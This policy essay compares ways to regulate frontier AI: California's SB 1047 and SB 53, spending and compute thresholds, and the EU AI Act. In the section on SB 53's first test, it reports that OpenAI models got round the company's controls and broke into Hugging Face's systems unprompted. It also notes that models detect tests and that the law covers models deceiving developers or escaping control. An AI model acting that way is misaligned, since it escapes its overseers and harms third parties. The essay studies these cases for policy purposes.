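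Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to make the "critical harm" assessment that Wang and colleagues criticise. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies renting out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model.

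For a violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to the public, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the detailed regulations.

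Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California AI bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). A California Assembly committee defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous", because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The committee also reassured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch, since the shutdown requirement applied only to copies controlled by the model's developer.

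Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

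Newsom's second complaint is essentially the case for application rules, and later events have weakened it. An internal test at OpenAI would have looked harmless by his criteria. He also overstated the burden on basic functions, because the bill's duties fell on the model's developer and did not apply anew each time a customer used the model to draft a letter. But Newsom did not reject all development rules. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences, provided they were based on evidence.

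### The California report

He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to gather that evidence. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which lawmakers draw on the companies' expertise but give outsiders the means to check the companies' claims.

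Much of the argument comes from history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed the uncertainty. Oil companies did the same with climate change, even though researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a company often knows the most about its product's dangers, and that the public needs both disclosure and independent checks to learn what the company knows. They do not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

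Supporters of regulating AI development cite the internet's history as a reason to act early. In 1988 a graduate student who wanted to count the machines online released a program that compromised 5% to 10% of them in a day. Researchers had pointed out weaknesses of this kind years before, but the network's basic design was already settled, and fixing it later proved hard.

Bommasani and colleagues derived a set of tools from these cases: published safety information, legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. None of these restricts which models a developer may build. The bill that followed, SB 53, took what a California Assembly analysis called "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

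### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The vetoed bill used the same threshold, so Newsom's complaint about smaller models also applies to the law he signed. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

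These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or an act such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

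Suppose a large developer builds a new coding agent and uses it in-house before selling it. Under SB 53 it has to do the following:

1. Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, how it secures unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish and justify it.
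2. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.
3. On releasing the model, publish a report that states its intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved.
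4. Report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

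The law also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

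But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments.

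Penalties are modest. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold for large developers. SB 53 also drops the old bill's most demanding provisions: the shutdown capability, the yearly audit, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the new board.

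The remaining duty is to make promises in public and keep them. The law does not set a safety level that models must reach, and because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. But customers, journalists and rivals can read the framework, and a company that promises conspicuously less than its competitors may have to explain why. New York and Illinois have since passed related laws.

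### How the law handled its first test

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in and that Wiener called this gap a mistake.

The break-in does not clearly meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and OpenAI mentioned none of these in its account. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's models got round its controls, but breaking through a barrier is not clearly deception.

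SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring a report. It defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm, through routes that included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it could not have argued that the event didn't count because nobody was hurt. The comparison suggests that a reporting rule should cover near misses, because a regulator told only about disasters gets the information too late to prevent them.

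In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Large companies can afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals, so OpenAI's request is weak evidence that the rule is a good one, but it makes it harder to argue that SB 53 is too strict. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). How California carries out its existing law is likely to affect AI policy well beyond the state, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that shares several contributors with the 2025 one.

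### Acting before a catastrophe

Critics of development rules say that the dangers are speculative. No AI model has caused a disaster of the size that SB 53 describes, but compliance costs begin immediately, and a law written for an imagined harm may guard against the wrong one. Bommasani and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing the "evidence dilemma" from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which is that precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

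Bommasani and colleagues reply that observed harm is only one kind of evidence, and that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The analogy is weaker than it looks because there is no theory of AI as reliable as the physics of bombs. They themselves report that some experts expect society-wide harm within months and others not for decades.

The companies' own tests are more persuasive. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The same researchers advise lawmakers to ask how much a model adds to the risk that search engines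 and other older technologies already pose. SB 53 adopts part of this approach by excluding risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

Since the summer of 2026, the objection has applied less to cyberattacks than to biological attacks. It is now on record that a model can break into a real company's systems without anyone asking it to, but the claim that a model would help someone carry out a biological attack is still an inference from tests.

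How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the law demands. A duty to disclose puts a relatively light burden on developers and produces some of the missing evidence, so it can make sense even to someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. A ban on release is a heavier burden and needs a stronger case. The objection that the dangers are speculative is therefore stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53.

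### What a test of the model can show

The other common objection, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that testing a model on its own leaves out the people and institutions around it. Bommasani and colleagues concede much of this. They call current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc", and add that models can often detect that they are in a test, so the results may understate the harm the models could do outside it.

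A development rule, though, only needs the test to reveal a dangerous ability, such as hacking. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that the hacking abilities it had seen in evaluations carry over to real-world settings. Its evidence was unusually direct, because its test had spilled into one.

The filters were off, so the incident reveals little about what a paying customer could do with the released product. It is more relevant to the risk from a thief who copies the weights and runs them without the filters, or from the developer's own staff, who may use a version without them.

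Some duties on developers do not depend on good tests. A company can secure its weights, report a break-in and avoid retaliating against whistleblowers without knowing exactly what its model can do. The objection that tests are unreliable applied more strongly to SB 1047, which would have banned a model's release if the developer judged the remaining risk unreasonable. The developer would have had to base much of that judgement on tests that might miss a dangerous ability.

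## The case for regulating companies, and the problem of choosing a threshold

Tests can miss what a model is able to do, so a law that bases its duties on a particular model depends on measurements nobody can yet make well. In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating companies instead. They argue that a statute on frontier AI should cover the few large businesses at the frontier and deal with their risky activities as a whole. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office and has since moved to OpenAI, according to the list of advisers in Ziosi, so the proposal would almost certainly apply to his current employer.

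### Banks, drugs and AI developers

American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, while many of its rules for banks and insurers depend on features of the firm, such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to the source of the danger. A bank's mismanagement can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually cannot become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Financial products also change quickly, while drug development changes little from year to year.

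They think an AI developer is more like a bank. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on its system, attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it, and the company must monitor it constantly to keep it safe. The analogy works best for models that a developer runs on its own machines. Published weights are closer to the pill, because the developer can no longer monitor or correct the copies.

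A rule on the company could cover dangers that come from combining models, as well as stolen training methods and sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety review, but using them together would create a risk. A company could also run hundreds of models in parallel on one task, each too small to fall under a rule on large models.

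A rule on models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models, and a duty to report every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in the models they train, store or use. A company would report sooner if it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Nobody would then have to decide whether an unreleased prototype, like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, was legally a separate model.

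The $1 billion threshold in their sample clause applies to research spending in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. The clause covers training on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person, or better. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a model trigger.

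Such a clause could impose duties ranging from disclosure of the company's riskiest activities to something like the continuous inspection that nuclear plants undergo. A middle option might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse little beyond some form of meaningful transparency, and say they may disagree with each other about the rest.

Their proposal leaves much to other laws. It does not cover narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces. They note that identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are already illegal, and accept that some uses of AI may need new laws.

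### How to count training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for a spending trigger rests heavily on the faults of the usual alternative, a threshold of training compute. Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, although writers often confuse it with a speed. (Ball and Ramakrishnan's own paper describes SB 1047's threshold as operations "per second".)

A rule of thumb gives the approximate total from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So:

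training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the common American threshold of 10²⁶. The same model would therefore face the EU's additional duties for the most capable models but would not be a frontier model in California. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American line. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the active part.)

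According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the example model on 10,000 of these chips would therefore take about 19 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, using what they call an optimistic rental price. At that rate, the example model would cost about $25 million, excluding staff and experiments.

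### What the count leaves out

The formula describes pre-training, which once accounted for nearly all the computation behind a model's abilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

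Inference is the computation a model uses to answer questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference could make a model below a legal threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains may level off for older models, though, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more computation. Counting inference toward the threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds all count training compute, and none imposes duties based on inference.

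Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also make a model much more capable with relatively little computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Gains of that size would make the example model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the American threshold, while barely increasing its official count.

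Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended counting pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total training compute and many downstream firms repeat it. The first reason has since weakened. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that all training after pre-training took 10% to 20% of the total, and many observers expected that share to grow.

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which existing models generate. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate this data toward the threshold, but other legislators could exclude it. They would also have to decide whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether a model is covered.

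A small model can also gain ability from a large one. In distillation, for example, the small model learns to imitate the large one's outputs, so most of the computation behind its ability counts toward the large model's total. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

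AI-automated research could make computation counts even less useful as a threshold. Suppose a covered model discovers a better design, and its developer uses it to train an equally capable successor with a tenth of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because of its origin, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. Under a spending trigger, the company stays covered either way. In November 2026, the California Governor's office published recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

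### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led a research group at Cohere, a model developer, which also published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay.

Much of her evidence is that some small models outperform larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. The smaller models won because of better data and training methods. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, occur in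 models far below either threshold. Vague rules for counting operations would also give developers an incentive to manipulate the count.

These comparisons show that size is a poor way to rank models from different years or with different training data, but they are weaker evidence about the largest models. By the formula, a model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU threshold, so the small models that beat others in Hooker's comparisons were far below it. Nothing in the comparisons suggests that these small models were dangerous.

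Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but each relationship is only approximate. They defend compute because developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins, which lets regulators act early. Developers also can't easily reduce it without making the model worse, and because it is expensive, small firms stay below the threshold. Cloud companies could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

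They would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before starting a fuller assessment. They also think most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

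The dispute with Hooker is therefore mostly about what happens after a model exceeds the threshold. The EU lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, so the threshold acts as something like a filter. California's SB 53 has no comparable second step, so the duties apply to a developer whose model exceeds the threshold, whatever the model can do. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and SB 53's disclosure rules roughly fit that principle. The mandatory standards and independent testing that California's officials now recommend would fit it less well.

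Verification is also weaker in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it reviewed rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A cloud company can confirm how much compute its customers used, but many of the largest training runs use chips the developer controls.

### How many models cross each line

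When President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly others would follow. They projected how much computation the world would use for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

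| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These figures are only a rough guide to how many models a law would cover. They include models that a company might never offer in the EU or the United States, and leave out modified versions that a law might cover. They are also based on spending patterns from before reasoning models. But the direction is clear, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, likewise concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds.

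A threshold could rise automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures.

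Whether a moving threshold is an improvement depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the definition in 2023, distinguish models at the leading edge from models above a certain level of danger. A moving threshold follows the leading edge, so it releases older models from regulation as newer ones overtake them. But an older model that could help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous when a better one is released. Heim and Koessler see more efficient training as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the covered models are harmless as a reason to raise it.

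The choice has become a political issue in the United States. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would classify models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that the leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, 10²⁶ currently matches Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, but it will stop matching as that threshold moves.

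### Who is wrongly caught and who is wrongly missed

California law sets out useful tests for any trigger. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only advise, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

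A trigger based on capability comes closest to measuring the danger itself. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, develop one. Such a trigger does poorly on California's first test because nobody knows what a model can do before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

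Spending is easier to predict because a company knows its budget, and accountants can audit what it spends. Spending is also a better measure than revenue, which SB 53 uses, because a laboratory can spend billions without having any revenue.

Some proposals combine measures. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes covering any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

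ARI's spending condition makes little difference at first, since anyone who can afford a 10²⁶ run probably spends about the required amount anyway. It would matter more as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost less than $9 million by late 2030. Many startups could then cross the compute threshold, and the spending condition would exempt most of them.

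SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, combines the same measures differently. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The low compute threshold would not harm startups, because the spending condition already excludes them. The bill would limit the share of their computing power that these companies may use for frontier research. Lifland and colleagues support it because they want AI development to slow down.

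| Trigger | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Models well behind the leaders, unless the developer proves the point | Small models with strong reasoning or distilled abilities |
| 10²⁶ operations (US states) | Few models today, but probably dozens by 2028 | The same small models, and larger ones like the worked example after strong reinforcement learning |
| $1 billion a year on AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | A big spender whose models lag behind or pose little danger | A small firm with a dangerous model |
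| Dangerous capability (Center for Data Innovation) | A model that does well in tests but adds little to real-world risk | A model whose developer tested badly or avoided testing |
| 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year on training (ARI) | Very few | A rich developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶, and a small firm with a dangerous model |

For duties of disclosure and supervision, a high threshold for spending seems the best of these options. The only companies it would wrongly cover can easily afford to comply, and it still works if training methods change. A compute threshold is still useful within such a law, for example to decide which of a covered company's models need testing first.

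### Small firms, split firms and foreign firms

The most serious objection is that a small company may build or obtain a dangerous model. According to SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy of the text, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and new legislation may then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit that they have no "very good answer" for that situation. They think strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

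They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to use the trigger to warn the government early, but the trigger does little to contain an ability once many people have it.

A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Toner and Fist point to a precedent in banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to break large payments into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through banking law's tests of common control. An artificial split would also be easy to notice because so few American companies are at the frontier. SB 53 already adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, as the California Department of Technology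 explains.

Creative accounting inside one company may be harder to deal with. A large technology firm could describe some of its AI research as product engineering or cloud infrastructure. Legislators would have to decide whether chips count when the company buys them or over the years it uses them, and how to count an engineer who splits her time between a frontier model and a search engine. Ball and Ramakrishnan list many such problems for compute but hardly mention them for spending. A company that spends $5 billion is above the threshold under any reasonable accounting method, so these problems matter mainly for companies close to it.

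Foreign companies that publish their model weights are a problem for any rule on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied the approach behind o1 by mid-2025. An American legislature can define developers to include such a company, but it cannot easily inspect the company's security, question its staff or audit its accounts. Americans could still download the company's models even if it ignored the law.

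Compute has an advantage over spending as a threshold because outsiders can estimate it. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, and if the developer has said how much data it used, the formula gives the training compute. If the developer hasn't, outsiders can make a rougher estimate. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI looked at which companies had enough hardware and searched for models with benchmark scores as high as those of models already known to be above that level. A regulator could use such estimates to decide which foreign models to test, even if it had no power over the companies that made them.

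## The European Union regulates both models and uses

No frontier developer is headquartered in the European Union, but the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act's scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists systems and models separately, and the rest of the law follows that division.

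The European Commission, the EU's executive, defends the division on the grounds that developers need to understand their models well enough for other companies to build on them and meet their own legal duties. A company that builds a hiring tool, for example, is responsible for how the tool treats applicants, but it can hardly meet that responsibility without knowing how the underlying model behaves. The Act also places further duties on the developers of the most capable models because of the risk of dangerous capabilities.

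### How a law about uses acquired a chapter on models

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use, so it was unclear how it applied to a model with no particular use. To fill this gap, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, proposed in 2022 that general-purpose models should meet requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

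In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Alex Engler (2022), then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote that the Council's draft rules for general-purpose AI "won't really work." He argued that a developer can improve a language model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased when somebody uses it to grade essays or search legal documents, and that good engineering cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular application at all. The draft would also have covered models used only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

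Engler still wanted developers to have obligations. A developer selling a model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use would have to give the customer the model itself, along with documentation about its data and training. The customer could then test the model as often as it liked inside the finished product. Such testing is difficult and expensive when the model stays on the developer's servers and the customer pays for every query. In exchange, the customer would take over full legal responsibility.

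He admitted his plan would do nothing about what he called proliferation harms, such as deepfakes and harassment by people with no product to sell, and might make them slightly worse. This weakness matters more now than in 2022. If every maker of hiring software held the weights of a frontier model, thieves would have many more places to steal them from.

OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty days after Engler's article appeared, and European legislators spent much of 2023 arguing about models like the one behind it. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It requires developers to pass on documentation, which was the less controversial half of Engler's proposal, but not to hand over their models.

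### What the Act requires at each layer

The Act's duties on uses of AI rise with the risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. It classes other uses as high-risk, including AI in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products. The makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Chatbot makers have to ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Most other uses carry few duties under the Act.

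Every model developer has to keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office. Under *Article 53*, this includes how the model was trained and tested and the results of evaluations. Developers also have to give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also manage risks, evaluate their models, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest that. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, according to *Commission starts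 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out a good evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides more in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

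Signing is voluntary, and it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, or it can show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories.)

Some rules apply to both layers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests safeguards that include changes to the model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A rule about one harmful use can therefore affect how developers build models.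 This is close to the exception for image generators that Wang and colleagues would allow.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

That regulation, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It added the two bans and postponed the high-risk duties. Duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of technical standards, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, but the final text sets fixed dates.

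The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The deadline was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. That count comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

The delay did not change the duties on model developers. So although the law began as a way to regulate uses, the parts now in force are mainly its rules for models, along with the bans and the transparency rules. An employer in the EU that uses a biased hiring tool today is subject to discrimination and data protection law, but not yet to the AI Act's high-risk chapter.

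### Who supervises the hiring tool, the medical app and the coding agent

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National governments choose the supervisors for most high-risk uses. They can use existing authorities or create new ones, as Cullen International's *All you need to know about the new AI Act* (2024) explains, but data protection authorities must have powers over certain systems in areas such as policing and migration.

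The Omnibus then moved part of the supervision of uses to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole charge of systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the original proposal as a further centralisation of enforcement.

| Case | Supervisor under the AI Act | When the main duties apply |
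|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | AI Office | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| A software firm's hiring tool, built on another company's model | National authority | December 2027 |
| A hiring tool that the model's developer sells itself | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the employer | December 2027 |
| A medical app that counts as a high-risk medical device | National authority, whoever made the app | August 2028 |
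| The developer's own general chatbot | AI Office | Since August 2026 for transparency |
| A coding agent that the developer uses only in-house | AI Office, if the Act applies | Disputed |

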